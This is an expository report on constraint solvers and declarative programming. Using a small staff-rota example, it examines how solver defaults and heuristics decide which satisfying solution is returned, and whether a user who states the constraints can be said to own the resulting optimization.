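# Constraint solvers and declarative programming: whose optimization is it when any satisfying solution will do?

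## What does it mean to state a problem and leave the solving to a program?

In declarative programming, a person describes the result she wants and leaves a program to work out the steps, which in ordinary programming she would write herself. Constraint programming is the branch of declarative programming that deals with timetables, rosters, factory schedules and similar problems, where a great many combinations are possible but only some satisfy all the rules. The user writes the rules, and a general-purpose program called a constraint solver looks for a combination that satisfies them.

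Constraint programming's best-known slogan, "the user states the problem, the computer solves it", comes from the computer scientist Eugene Freuder. Freuder (1997) argued, in *In Pursuit of the Holy Grail*, that constraint programming was bringing computing closer to "true declarative programming". Barták quotes the slogan in the opening pages of his survey, *Constraint Programming*, and traces the ambition behind it to work of the 1960s and 1970s, including Ivan Sutherland's Sketchpad, a graphics system with which people drew and moved constrained geometric figures on a screen.

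Freuder has since assessed the field's progress twice. In *Holy Grail Redux*, Freuder (2007) found the first ten years disappointing, in large part because researchers had kept making algorithms faster, while he had wanted constraint programs to become easier to write and use. He placed a way of acquiring "a complete and correct representation of real problems" high on his list of things still missing. In *Progress towards the Holy Grail*, Freuder (2018) was more optimistic but still saw many challenges. Tsouros, Verhaeghe and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Holy Grail 2.0* that users must still know the formalism and follow its rules. According to *CP-Agent* (2025), a paper on automating the translation of ordinary problem descriptions into formal ones, this translation takes deep expertise in both the problem's domain and the modelling framework. Stating the problem therefore still takes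 users a fair amount of work, with a fair number of chances for error.

The slogan also suggests that if the user has stated her problem completely and any solution will do, the computer contributes only labour, and she deserves the credit for whatever optimizing went into the result. To judge this view, we need to know exactly what she states, what she gets back, and what "any solution will do" means.

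### Variables, domains and constraints

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables (the unknowns), a domain for each variable (the values it may take), and constraints (relations that restrict the values the variables may take together). A solution gives every variable a value from its domain so that all the constraints hold. Barták's definition requires finite domains, and he estimates that probably more than 95% of industrial constraint applications use them.

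Rossi, van Beek and Walsh (2006), in *Constraint Programming*, illustrate the definition with university exam scheduling. The variables are the times and places of the exams. One constraint is that a room can't hold more students than its capacity, and another is that two exams can't take place at the same time if some student has to sit both.

A smaller problem will be useful from here on. Three workers, Ana, Ben and Caro, cover four days, Monday to Thursday. One worker is on duty each day, and nobody works two days running. The user is the manager who needs the rota. She can write it with four variables, x₁ to x₄, one for each day. Each has the domain {Ana, Ben, Caro}, and there are three constraints:

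x₁ ≠ x₂, x₂ ≠ x₃, x₃ ≠ x₄.

Three workers can fill four days in 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways. The constraints leave 24 of these rotas (3 × 2 × 2 × 2), because any of the three can work on Monday, but each later day must go to one of the two who did not work the day before.

The choice of variables, rather than a constraint, ensures that one worker is on duty each day, because each variable has exactly one value. A user therefore states part of her problem by deciding what the unknowns are, and she can easily do so without noticing.

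In this report, a *specification* is the whole formal statement of what a solution must satisfy. In constraint solving, it consists of variables, domains and constraints, while other systems use other ingredients. A *satisfying solution* is anything that meets every condition in the specification. For the rota, that is an assignment of workers to days, but for other problems it could be a plan, a proof or a program.

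### Four kinds of solver, from the user's side

A SAT (satisfiability) solver works with variables that can only be true or false. The user supplies a formula made of clauses, all of which must be true. Each clause lists alternatives, at least one of which must hold. *Satisfiability Solvers* (Gomes, Kautz and colleagues, 2008) gives the example (a or not b) and (not a or c or d) and (b or d). Making a and d true satisfies all three clauses, whatever the values of b and c. The solver returns a satisfying assignment or reports that there is none. The rota needs twelve variables, such as "Ana on Monday" and "Ben on Monday", and 25 clauses. Four clauses put somebody on duty each day, twelve rule out two people on the same day, and nine rule out the same person on consecutive days. Here the user does have to spell out "one worker a day". Writing the clauses by hand is tedious, but *Satisfiability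 Solvers* reports that solvers could often handle structured problems with over a million variables.

SMT solvers, where the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories, keep the "and", "or" and "not" but also accept statements of arithmetic and some other branches of mathematics. Many read a common input language, SMT-LIB (2026). The running example in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, an introduction to these tools, is a workshop schedule, of which this is a cut-down version. Two jobs need the same machine, one for three hours and one for two, and both must finish within eight hours. With p and q for their starting times, the user writes

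p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, p + 3 ≤ 8, q + 2 ≤ 8, and (q ≥ p + 3 or p ≥ q + 2).

The last condition keeps the jobs from overlapping. The solver might return p = 0 and q = 3. It might equally return q = 0 and p = 5, which meets every condition but leaves the machine idle for three hours between the jobs.

In logic programming the user writes facts and rules, and the system works out what follows from them. The oldest widely used language of this kind is Prolog, in which the rota looks like this:

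```
worker(ana).  worker(ben).  worker(caro).
rota(A,B,C,D) :- worker(A), worker(B), worker(C), worker(D),
                 A \= B, B \= C, C \= D.
```

The second statement defines A, B, C, D as a rota if all four are workers and neighbours differ. The user then types the query `rota(A,B,C,D)` and gets values for the four letters. The first answer is Ana, Ben, Ana, Ben. If she asks for another, she gets Ana, Ben, Ana, Caro, and she can continue through all 24.

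Answer set programming is a younger relative of Prolog in which a solution is a whole set of facts that hold together. Once the user has listed the days and the workers, two lines are enough:

```
{ on(D,W) : worker(W) } = 1 :- day(D).
:- on(D,W), on(D+1,W).
```

The first line assigns exactly one worker to each day, and the second forbids any worker from working on both day D and day D+1. Under the rules of the ASP Competition, a contest for such systems, a solver outputs either "UNSATISFIABLE" or a list of facts that serves as a witness, such as on(1,ben), on(2,caro), on(3,ben), on(4,ana).

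A classical planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The user describes the initial state, the goal and the available actions, each with preconditions (what must be true before anyone can take it) and effects (what it changes). Suppose Ana and Ben are in the office, Ana has the key, and Caro is outside. A person who is outside can enter, and a person in the office who has the key can hand it to someone else in the office. The goal is for Caro to have the key. The planner could return "Caro enters, Ana hands Caro the key", but "Ana hands Ben the key, Caro enters, Ben hands Caro the key" also reaches the goal. Ana and Ben could also pass the key back and forth any number of times first, so this problem has infinitely many solutions, whereas the rota has 24.

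The four kinds of tool overlap a good deal in their underlying techniques. Nareyek, Freuder and colleagues (2005), in *Constraints and AI Planning*, reported growing interest in constraint techniques as a framework for planning. Gomes and colleagues describe how a program can turn a planning problem into a SAT formula once the plan's length is limited, and can translate answer set programs in a similar way. The translation is automatic and hidden from the user, who works in the language that suits her problem and may never learn which method produced the answer.

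### Any solution, the best solution, and the check

A user can want different things from the same set of constraints. Barták distinguishes a request for "just one solution, with no preference as to which one" from requests for all solutions and for an optimal, or at least a good, one. The last request needs an objective function, which gives each solution a score. In the exam example of Rossi and colleagues, the university might want the timetable that takes up the fewest days. The workshop problem above has no objective function, so every schedule that finishes within eight hours is equally acceptable, including the one with the three-hour gap.

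The two requests are more alike than they look. A user whose solver only answers yes or no can still find the shortest schedule by lowering the time limit until the answer changes. There is a schedule with five hours and none with four, so five is the best possible. An objective function, in turn, does not always leave only one answer. Suppose the manager wants a rota that gives Caro as few days as possible. Two rotas give her none, Ana-Ben-Ana-Ben and Ben-Ana-Ben-Ana, so they tie. We can treat "has the best score" as a further condition, which all the tied rotas satisfy. With or without an objective, several solutions may remain, and the solver returns one. The *residual choice* is the choice among satisfying solutions that the specification leaves to the solver. It depends on how the solver searches.

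One program can find a solution and another can confirm it. Checking a rota takes only three comparisons, however long the search took. It is harder to confirm that no solution exists, because no single assignment demonstrates it. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* allows a solver three answers, "SATISFIABLE", "UNSATISFIABLE" and "UNKNOWN". A solver that answers "SATISFIABLE" also prints the values it found, if the track requires them. A solver that answers "UNSATISFIABLE" in the main track must write out a proof, which a separate program checks. The organisers provide formally verified checkers. The SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* disqualify a solver for one wrong assignment or faulty proof. The 2026 rules of SMT-COMP, the corresponding contest for SMT solvers, include a model-validation track, where "model" means a satisfying assignment.

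A user with a good checker does not have to trust the solver's search, however strange it is, because the checker will catch a mistake in the output. But the checker only compares the output with the specification. If the manager wanted something she did not write down, the checker cannot test for it.

### What the user wrote and what she would accept

Let S, the *solution set*, be the set of all solutions that satisfy a specification. S follows from the specification by logic alone, and for the rota it has 24 members. Let A, the *acceptable set*, be the set of all solutions the user would accept if she understood them fully. Nobody writes A down, and the user may not be able to list its members.

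The words "if she understood them fully" exclude from A any rota that a manager approves only because she overlooked something. If she approves a rota on Friday and remembers on Wednesday that Ana had booked the day off, that rota was never in A.

"Any solution will do" can now mean either of two things:

The *acceptance condition* holds when every satisfying solution is acceptable to the user (S ⊆ A, where S is the set of satisfying solutions and A is the set of solutions she accepts). The *indifference condition* holds when she also prefers none of the satisfying solutions to any other.

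Indifference is the stronger demand, since whoever meets it meets the acceptance condition as well. (The definition has to include acceptability. A user could be perfectly indifferent among 24 rotas all of which she would tear up.)

The acceptance condition can hold while the indifference condition fails. Suppose the manager would accept any of the 24 rotas, so that S ⊆ A, but would rather everybody got a turn. Six of the rotas alternate between two workers and leave the third out for the whole week, and the other 18 use all three. She prefers any of the 18 to any of the six. The Prolog program's first answer, Ana-Ben-Ana-Ben, is one of the six, so she would accept it but would have preferred a rota that uses all three workers.

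Users' complaints divide roughly along these lines. In *Explaining Ourselves*, Freuder (2017) observes that a user may be dissatisfied with a correct solution because she specified the problem incompletely, incorrectly or inadequately, and that when several solutions exist, she may want to know why she got this one. In the first case, the solution may well be outside A. Asking "why this one?" makes sense even when every solution in S is acceptable, and it matters most when she would have preferred another.

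The manager could try to close the gap by adding a constraint that everyone works at least once. S shrinks to the 18 rotas she likes better, and if nothing else matters to her, the indifference condition now holds. But she has also ruled out six rotas that she was willing to accept. If Caro then falls ill for the week, the new specification has no satisfying solution, while the old one still has two. The manager has written a preference as a requirement. Soft constraints, which are conditions that are better met than not, exist for such cases.

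This specification is *too tight* because it excludes solutions the user would accept. A specification is *too loose* when it allows solutions the user would reject. If Ana is away on Wednesday and the manager forgets to write it down, 8 of the 24 rotas put Ana on duty that day. Leaving out a constraint that seems too obvious to mention can do more damage. If the SAT version of the rota omits the twelve clauses that rule out two people on the same day, the number of satisfying solutions rises from 24 to 72, and the 48 new ones all have at least one day with two people on duty. A specification can also have both faults. If the manager insists that everyone works and forgets Ana's leave, she excludes Ben-Caro-Ben-Caro, which she would have accepted, and allows Ben-Caro-Ana-Ben, which she cannot use.

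A specification breaks the acceptance condition only by being too loose. Tightening it never adds an unacceptable solution to S, and if S is empty, the condition holds trivially. Overly tight specifications can still cause problems, and they are common. Rossi and colleagues note that many real problems are over-constrained, meaning that no assignment meets every condition the user would like to impose. The user can tell when this happens, because the solver reports that there is no solution. SMT-COMP has a track for unsatisfiable cores, subsets of the conditions that already cannot hold together, which help the user decide which conditions to remove first.

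A problem statement that is too loose gives no such signal. The solver returns "SATISFIABLE" and the checker confirms that the solution is valid. According to Freuder, much of the research on explaining solvers' answers has dealt with problems that have no solution as stated. Successful answers have received little attention, he suggests, probably because they look easy to explain by showing that the solution meets each constraint. For Ben-Caro-Ana-Ben, that explanation takes three correct lines, even though nobody comes in on Wednesday.

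## When many solutions satisfy the specification, what decides which one the solver returns?

Twenty-four rotas satisfy the manager's three constraints equally well. The one she gets depends on which unknown the program fills in first, which value it tries first, what it does after running into a contradiction and, in some programs, a random number. People who build solvers choose nearly all of these settings to make the search fast, but the settings also determine which solution the solver returns. A formula with three variables can show how.

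### Clause learning, step by step

Most SAT solvers used in practice rely on conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. *Propositional SAT Solving* (Marques-Silva and Malik, 2018) traces CDCL to two solvers of the mid-1990s, GRASP and relsat, which added clause learning to an older form of backtracking search. A CDCL solver assigns variables one at a time. Whenever it reaches a contradiction, it derives a new clause that keeps it from repeating the mistake.

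Take these three clauses, where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

(x₁ ∨ x₂), (x₁ ∨ x₃), (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃).

Suppose the variables record whether Ana, Ben and Caro come to a meeting, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The clauses then require Ana or Ben, Ana or Caro, and not both Ben and Caro. Three of the eight possible assignments satisfy all the clauses: Ana alone (1,0,0), Ana with Ben (1,1,0), and Ana with Caro (1,0,1).

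A solver that takes the variables in numerical order and always tries 0 first proceeds as follows.

1. It decides on a value for the first variable, x₁ = 0.
2. It propagates. If all the alternatives in a clause but one are already false, the last one has to be true. With x₁ = 0, the first clause forces x₂ = 1 and the second forces x₃ = 1. The third clause is now false, which is a conflict.
3. It analyses the conflict by combining the clauses involved. From (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) and (x₁ ∨ x₃) it follows that (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), whatever x₃ may be. Combining that with (x₁ ∨ x₂) leaves just x₁.
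4. It learns the clause x₁, which means that it adds x₁ to the formula.
5. It jumps back, undoing x₁ = 0 and everything that followed from it. The learned clause now forces x₁ = 1.

Two variables remain. The solver tries x₂ = 0, then x₃ = 0, finds no conflict, and returns (1,0,0). Ana comes alone.

The learned clause follows logically from the original three, so adding it removes no solutions. It only rules out a part of the search that contains none. The jump matters more in large formulas. If the solver had made ten unrelated decisions before it reached x₁, the learned clause would depend on none of them, and the solver would go straight back to the beginning instead of revising its latest decision. If a conflict arises with no decisions left to undo, the formula has no solution.

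If the same solver tries 1 first, it sets x₁ = 1, which satisfies two of the clauses, and then x₂ = 1, which forces x₃ = 0. It returns (1,1,0) without a conflict, and this time Ben has to come too. The solver finds the third solution if it still tries 1 first but takes the variables in reverse order. Then x₃ = 1 forces x₂ = 0, which forces x₁ = 1. The same formula gives three different answers under three settings, and the person who wrote it may not know about any of those settings.

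She did decide one thing herself, that Ana comes. *CadiBack* (Biere, Froleyks and Wang, 2023) presents a tool for finding a formula's backbone, the set of values that all its satisfying assignments share. Here the backbone is x₁ = 1, which no settings can change. The rota's backbone is empty, because on any given day each worker is on duty in some of the 24 rotas and off duty in others.

### Defaults, memory and restarts

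Researchers call the value a solver tries for a variable its phase or polarity, and widely used solvers have had opposite defaults. An early version of MiniSat, a small solver on which many others build, always tried false first, according to *Better Decision Heuristics in CDCL through Local Search and Target Phases* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Debian's manual page for CaDiCaL 1.7.4, *CADICAL(1)*, lists true as the initial phase. It also lists well over a hundred advanced options, including one that reverses the order of the variables.

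Users sometimes notice the effects of these defaults without recognizing the cause. In *Minimum true variables* (2017), a thread in MiniSat's discussion group, a user observed that the solver seemed to make as few variables true as possible, and asked whether this was by design or by chance. Michael Tautschnig replied that the default polarity was false. Allen Van Gelder warned that another satisfying assignment might have even fewer true variables. The meeting example shows why. If we drop the third clause, so that Ben and Caro may both come, the solver that tries 0 first keeps Ana away and returns (0,1,1). A solver that minimized the number of true variables would return (1,0,0), with only Ana attending.

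Most solvers now combine the default with phase saving, which records each variable's last value and tries it first the next time the solver has to choose a value for that variable. Cai and colleagues explain the benefit using a formula made of independent parts. A jump back may erase a good assignment for a part unrelated to the conflict, and phase saving restores it with little extra work. Phase saving changes the answer in the meeting example. The solver that tries 0 first had set x₂ = 1 by propagation before it met the conflict. With phase saving, it tries x₂ = 1 again after the jump and returns (1,1,0) instead of (1,0,0), so Ben is in the meeting because of a mistake early in the search.

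Restarts also affect which solution a solver returns. Marques-Silva and Malik describe experiments from the late 1990s in which a solver that made some choices at random took enormously varying amounts of time on the same formula. Solvers therefore abandon the current assignment from time to time and begin again, keeping the clauses they have learned. Many also reset the remembered values at intervals, which is called rephasing. Cai and colleagues do this using local search, which starts from a complete assignment and changes one variable at a time to reduce the number of false clauses. At each restart, their solver has a 65% chance of replacing its remembered values with the latest local search result, 20% and 5% chances of using two other stored results, and a 10% chance of leaving the values unchanged. They chose these probabilities by trying every combination in steps of five percentage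 points.

None of these settings affects the guarantee that a correct solver returns a member of S if S has any. According to the same paper, saved phases can take any values because phase selection affects neither the solver's correctness nor whether it eventually stops.

Solvers usually compute their random numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence. CaDiCaL's default seed is 0, so a user who runs the same version twice on the same file with the same settings should get the same solution. Cai and colleagues keep their local search repeatable by limiting how many times it reads from memory instead of how long it runs. With a time limit, a user could get a different solution because her computer was busy with something else.

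Leonard (2010) had to change the solver because he cared which solution it returned. His *Package zeroinstall :: Package injector :: Module sat* adapts MiniSat's design for a program that selects which versions of software packages to install together. His notes in the code list three main differences from the original. One is a new type of clause that allows at most one of its alternatives to be true. Another is that "We care about which solution we find", and the third is that the solver always selects the same versions for the same input. He therefore left out random restarts.

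### Arithmetic, logic programs and plans

In an SMT solver, choices arise in two places. In the workshop problem, the three-hour job starts at p and the two-hour job at q, and the condition "q ≥ p + 3 or p ≥ q + 2" keeps them from overlapping. A common type of SMT solver represents the two inequalities with true/false variables, a and b, and passes (a ∨ b) to a SAT solver. When the SAT solver proposes values, a separate arithmetic program checks whether the corresponding inequalities can hold together. If a and b are both true, they can't, since each job would have to start after the other had finished. The arithmetic program then sends back the clause (¬a ∨ ¬b), and the SAT solver tries again. Marques-Silva and Malik describe such a solver as computing satisfying assignments until one of them yields a solution to the whole problem or none is left.

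The default phase therefore decides the order of the jobs. The three-hour job goes first if the solver tries a = 1 and second if it tries a = 0. The arithmetic program then chooses the times, picking one of ten whole-hour schedules for whichever order the SAT search chose. SMT solvers inherit much of the machinery described above. CVC4 builds on MiniSat, marking the variables that stand for theory statements such as these inequalities and adding phase saving. Z3 has its own settings, *sat params*, with options for random and remembered phases and a default interval of 1,000 conflicts between resets.

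Prolog's choice is easier to follow because the user can work it out from her own file. Prolog tries facts and rules from top to bottom, and the conditions within a rule from left to right. When a condition fails, it returns to the most recent choice and tries the next option. The rota program starts with Ana on all four days and changes Thursday's worker most often, so it rejects ten combinations before it reaches Ana, Ben, Ana, Ben. If the manager lists the workers in the opposite order, the program has the same 24 answers, but the first is now Caro, Ben, Caro, Ben. Whoever is last in the list gets no days in the first answer. The manager wrote that order herself, though she presumably thought of it as a list of staff, not a ranking.

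A planner usually chooses its next step with a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal. In the earlier example, Caro is outside, Ana has the key, and Caro needs it. Suppose the heuristic estimates the number of actions still needed. The estimate starts at two, falls to one if Caro enters, and stays at two if Ana hands the key to Ben. A planner that always takes the action that leads to the lowest estimate returns the short plan, in which Caro enters and Ana gives her the key.

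A cruder heuristic counts the unmet goals. There is only one goal, so both opening moves score 1 and the planner needs a rule for ties. If it takes the action listed first, and handing over is listed before entering, Ana gives Ben the key. The planner continues from there, skipping states it has already seen. Caro enters, and Ben hands her the key. The plan passes the key through Ben unnecessarily because of the order in which somebody listed the actions.

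### What the designers of heuristics aim at

Constraint programmers have long studied which variable to fill in next and which value to try. According to Rossi and colleagues, many of the most important rules for choosing variables pick the one with the fewest remaining values, while many rules for choosing values pick the one most likely to be part of a solution. They also report that a small change, even in how a solver breaks ties, can greatly affect the running time. For the rota, this kind of value rule produces a tie at every choice, because eight rotas remain whoever works on Monday, and on each later day the two eligible workers leave equally many ways to finish. The tie-breaking rule therefore determines the whole rota.

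Researchers judge heuristics by speed. Cai and colleagues counted how many formulas each solver finished within 5,000 seconds and averaged the running times, with a penalty for failures. Two solvers that return different satisfying assignments in the same time get the same score. By this standard their changes worked well, especially on satisfiable formulas from real applications, and they credit such techniques with much of the improvement seen at the SAT Competition 2020.

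More recently, *AutoSAT* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rewrite the heuristics of EasySAT, a simple CDCL solver, by repeatedly modifying its code and searching for versions that performed better on a given set of problems. The resulting solvers outperformed MiniSat, including versions with tuned parameters, on 12 of 19 test sets, and the much stronger Kissat, including its tuned versions, on four. When asked to write a complete solver from scratch, the models produced code too simple to compete.

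Sun and colleagues also describe NeuroBack, which is more relevant here because it sets the phases themselves. Its designers trained a neural network on about 120,000 formulas to predict each variable's value by approximating the backbone, and Kissat uses the predictions as its initial phases. They reported that this solved more problems from the 2022 and 2023 SAT Competitions. A backbone variable has the same value in every solution, so a correct prediction saves time without affecting the final value. For any other variable, the prediction is another default, but it comes from patterns in the training data, and a user would struggle to find out why it is 1 rather than 0.

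A manager who updates her solver may get a different rota, even though her specification is unchanged and both versions of the solver are correct.

### Which rota comes back

Any search that fills in the days in order and tries the workers alphabetically returns the same rota as the Prolog program: Ana, Ben, Ana, Ben. Ana is eligible again on Wednesday and comes first alphabetically, and Ben is the first eligible worker on Thursday, so Caro never works.

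The SAT version of the rota behaves in much the same way. Imagine a bare solver that takes the twelve variables in the order "Ana on Monday", "Ben on Monday", "Caro on Monday", "Ana on Tuesday" and so on. If it tries true first, it also returns Ana, Ben, Ana, Ben. If it tries false first, it rules out Ana and then Ben for Monday, which forces Caro, and it goes on to return Caro, Ben, Caro, Ben. Now Ana has the week off. (A full-scale solver might reorder the variables or simplify the formula first, and return something else.)

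Only six of the 24 rotas (25%) leave somebody out, and both defaults returned one of them. Bad luck is a less plausible explanation over ten days, when the constraints allow 3 × 2⁹ = 1,536 rotas. Still only six of these (0.4%) leave somebody out, because such a rota has to alternate between the other two people, with three ways to choose the pair and two ways to choose who starts. The alphabetical search still returns one of the six, because nothing forces it to try Caro. A manager who runs the program every Friday gets the same answer each time, so Caro is left off every rota until the program or the staff list changes.

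The constraints do not favour such rotas. If the search instead tries first, for each day, the worker who follows yesterday's in the alphabet, going back to Ana after Caro, it returns Ana, Ben, Caro, Ana, and over ten days everyone works at least three of them. The two searches are equally simple and fast here. Either result suits a manager who would be content with any of the 24 rotas, but a manager who assumed that "any solution" meant a typical solution has misunderstood how her program works.

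### Drawing a solution at random

To get a typical solution, she could ask for uniform sampling, which gives every satisfying solution the same chance of selection. This is easy for the four-day rota. She draws Monday's worker from the three names and tosses a coin between the two eligible workers on each later day, so every rota has a chance of 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/24. Caro never works in two of the 24 rotas, a chance of one in twelve. Over ten days, that chance falls to 2 in 1,536.

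Randomizing a solver's phases does not generally produce a uniform sample. In the meeting example, suppose a solver without phase saving takes the variables in order and tosses a coin for each free choice. Whatever it tries for x₁, it ends up with x₁ = 1. If the coin then gives x₂ = 1, Caro has to stay away, and the result is (1,1,0). If it gives x₂ = 0, another toss decides between (1,0,0) and (1,0,1). The solver therefore returns (1,1,0) half the time and each of the other two solutions a quarter of the time, rather than each a third of the time. To correct this, it would have to choose x₂ = 0 with probability 2/3, because two of the three solutions have x₂ = 0.

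To give every solution an equal chance, a solver would need to know how many solutions each choice leaves open. Computer scientists call counting all the satisfying assignments of a formula model counting, as RBC Borealis explains in a tutorial on SAT solvers, and it is generally much harder than finding one. Approximate methods avoid part of this difficulty. One method adds random conditions, each requiring that an odd (or an even) number of some randomly selected variables be true. These conditions divide the solutions into many small groups of roughly equal size, and the program lists every solution in one group and picks from that list at random. Most users don't ask for this kind of sampling, and ordinary solvers don't attempt the extra work.

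### Measuring what is left open

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a rough way to measure how much the manager decided and how much the search did. The measure is the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by someone's preferences, as the outcome reached. A smaller fraction means more optimization. The base-2 logarithm of the inverted fraction expresses the amount in bits, where each bit stands for a halving of the possibilities.

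If a manager accepts all 24 rotas and has no preference among them, 24 of the 81 possible outcomes are at least as good as the one she gets, so her specification accounts for log₂(81/24) ≈ 1.75 bits. By extension, we can measure the residual choice by the number of halvings needed to narrow the 24 rotas to one, which is log₂(24) ≈ 4.58 bits. A Sudoku with a single solution has zero residual choice.

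| Problem | Possible assignments | Satisfying solutions | Bits fixed by the specification | Bits left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 8 | 3 | 1.42 | 1.58 |
| Four-day rota | 81 | 24 | 1.75 | 4.58 |
| Ten-day rota | 59,049 | 1,536 | 5.26 | 10.58 |
| Sudoku with 51 empty cells | 9⁵¹ | 1 | about 162 | 0 |

By this count the search settles more of the four-day rota than the manager does, but the number of bits she fixes depends on which assignments we count as possible. The SAT version of the rota has twelve true/false variables and so 4,096 possible assignments, including some that put all three workers on duty at once and some that put nobody on duty. Of these, 24 satisfy the clauses, so the specification now fixes 7.42 bits, although the manager wants the same thing as before. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, builds this dependence into its general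 setup by assuming a default distribution, which describes what to expect if nobody acts. Both versions leave 4.58 bits open, because that figure depends only on the number of satisfying solutions.

Bits don't measure effort either. A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure ignores how many attempts a search makes. This is true of the Sudoku, whose 162 bits are the same whether a solver fills the grid in a millisecond or an hour.

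Bits don't measure importance either. Yudkowsky himself imagines a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Setting it correctly takes one bit, the same as calling a coin toss. The rota is a milder case if the manager also wants everybody to get a turn. On the four-day rota, narrowing the choice from any of the 24 rotas to one of the 18 that use all three workers takes log₂(24/18) ≈ 0.42 bits, less than a tenth of the bits her constraints left open. Over ten days the same wish takes only about 0.006 bits, because 1,530 of the 1,536 rotas already fulfil it. Yet whether Caro gets any work depends on that wish, because the alphabetical search always returns a rota without Caro.

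## Why would the search count as the user's own when any solution will do?

A manager who truly doesn't mind which of the 24 rotas she gets has lost nothing to the alphabetical search. The search settled more bits of the rota than her constraints did, but none of those bits made the result better or worse by her standards. The argument for calling the whole optimization hers goes like this:

1. The user's own specification fixes everything about the outcome that matters to her.
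2. A correct solver returns a satisfying solution, so it settles only what the specification leaves open.
3. Therefore the solver settles only what she is indifferent to.
4. Therefore nothing but her specification selected any feature of the outcome that matters to her.

A user in that position *owns the optimization*: through her own specification, she has fixed everything about the outcome that matters to her.

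A checker can confirm that the solver's output satisfies the specification, so the dispute is about whether the specification fixes everything that matters. In the workshop problem, two jobs share a machine, and the solver's default phase determines which goes first. Suppose each job belongs to a different customer, and the workshop's owner cares about both customers equally. Who has to wait matters to her in one sense, since she is sorry for that customer, but she has compared the two schedules and finds them equally good. The argument works if a difference "matters" only when it makes one outcome better than another on the whole, and we should read the word that way.

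### Changing the solver

Users can seldom list everything that matters to them, but we can test whether they care which solution they get by swapping the solver for another correct one. A user has a complaint if she would rather have had the other solution. Complaints about price or running time don't count. A manager who wants everybody to get a turn will complain if she gets Ana-Ben-Ana-Ben and learns that another program would have returned Ana-Ben-Caro-Ana, but a manager with no preference won't.

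Trying two or three real solvers is not enough, because they may share a default and return the same solution by accident. The test has to cover every correct solver that anyone could write. For each satisfying solution, someone could write a correct solver that tries that solution first and searches further only if it fails the check. A user therefore passes the test only if she prefers no member of S to any other. The test also covers a solver written by someone who dislikes Caro and puts her last on purpose.

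The test must also cover everything the user cares about. A manager may be indifferent among the 24 rotas for any single week and still object to a month in which Caro never works. If she runs a one-week specification every Friday, she has never stated what she wants from the month. The optimization of the month is hers only if she writes constraints that span it.

### Picking and choosing

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing an option from picking one. People choose when they decide on the basis of reasons, so that the act is "determined by the differences in one's preferences" (quoted in Cass Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*). They pick when they have to take one of several options and are strictly indifferent between them, as when a shopper takes one can from a row of identical soup cans.

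In *Opting*, a later essay about life-changing decisions, Ullmann-Margalit gives another example, in which someone offers you a bowl of sweets that all look the same to you. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none, so the sweets meet the indifference condition. She adds that picking need not be trivial. A case counts as picking because the person's preferences are symmetrical, however much is at stake. A hospital with two equally good schedules for its operating theatres can pick one, although the schedule is a serious matter.

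Peter Stone (2011) explains in *The Concept of Picking* that when reasons fail to single out an option, a person falls back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. For the user of a solver, that process is the variable order and the default phase. The designers chose these settings for speed, without considering who would work on Monday in a user's schedule.

Marc Champagne objects in *Don't Be an Ass* (2015) that adding a cause of this kind turns picking into choosing. He is discussing a suggestion by the social theorist Jon Elster that some value-neutral feature, such as one option catching the eye, settles which option a person picks. Stone's account seems more plausible for solvers, because we can trace exactly why a program returned Ana-Ben-Ana-Ben without finding anything that counts in that rota's favour.

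Stone also concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. If Caro asks why she has no shifts, the manager can tell her the cause, which is that the program tries names alphabetically. A manager who chose the rota would also owe her a reason for preferring it to the others, but one who let the program pick can justify it only by saying that no other rota was better. That may be true by the manager's standards and still not satisfy Caro.

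### What program theory allows

Computer scientists had met the same situation from the programmer's side. In 1975 Edsger Dijkstra introduced a small programming language in which a program may leave some of its own choices open. The programmer lists several commands, each behind a condition called a guard, and the computer may run any command whose guard is true. This program sets m to the larger of x and y:

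```
if  x ≥ y  →  m := x
[]  y ≥ x  →  m := y
fi
```

When x equals y, both guards are true and either command may run, with the same result. In other programs the results differ. For example, if a program must find the position of a largest number in the list 3, 7, 7, "second" and "third" are both correct, and the programmer can leave open which one it returns.

To prove such a program correct, the programmer has to show that at least one guard is always true and that every command whose guard is true leads to a right answer. Computer scientists call the open choice among these commands demonic, because the proof has to hold even if a demon makes it. The acceptance condition is equally strict.

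From this, programming theorists developed the idea of *refinement*. Write out(P) for the set of results that a program P might return. When a specification has at least one satisfying solution, P refines it if P always finishes and out(P) ⊆ S. If the acceptance condition also holds, then

out(P) ⊆ S ⊆ A,

so everything P might return is acceptable to the user. A developer may therefore replace one implementation with another, without asking the user, as long as the new one still meets the specification. A program that always returns Ana-Ben-Ana-Ben refines "return any of the 24 rotas", and so does one that draws a rota at random. So does the program by the person who dislikes Caro.

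Refinement guarantees only that the user gets something she accepts, which is less than the ownership argument claims. (Some properties, secrecy among them, can also hold for a specification and fail for a program that refines it.)

### Who did the work?

An obvious objection is that the argument gives the solver too little credit. Whoever types in the 30 clues of a Sudoku has done about a minute's work, while the solver has done the hard part and found the one correct grid. But every correct solver would have returned that grid. The clues made it the right answer, and the search found out which grid it was. To find a solution is one contribution and to set the standard for it is another, and owning the optimization, as defined here, depends only on the standard. (The AI researcher Joar Skalse similarly separates programs that compute the answer to a stated problem from systems that act on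 their surroundings.)

This reply leaves the user with less of the credit. When one mathematician states a conjecture and another proves it, most people give more of the credit to the one who found the proof. If finding solutions deserves credit, then solvers, or at least the people who build them, deserve a good deal of it. The argument shows that the user's standard accounts for everything she values in the result, but not that she deserves the praise for producing it. On this point, Freuder's slogan suggested a view that went too far, that the computer contributes only labour and the user deserves the credit.

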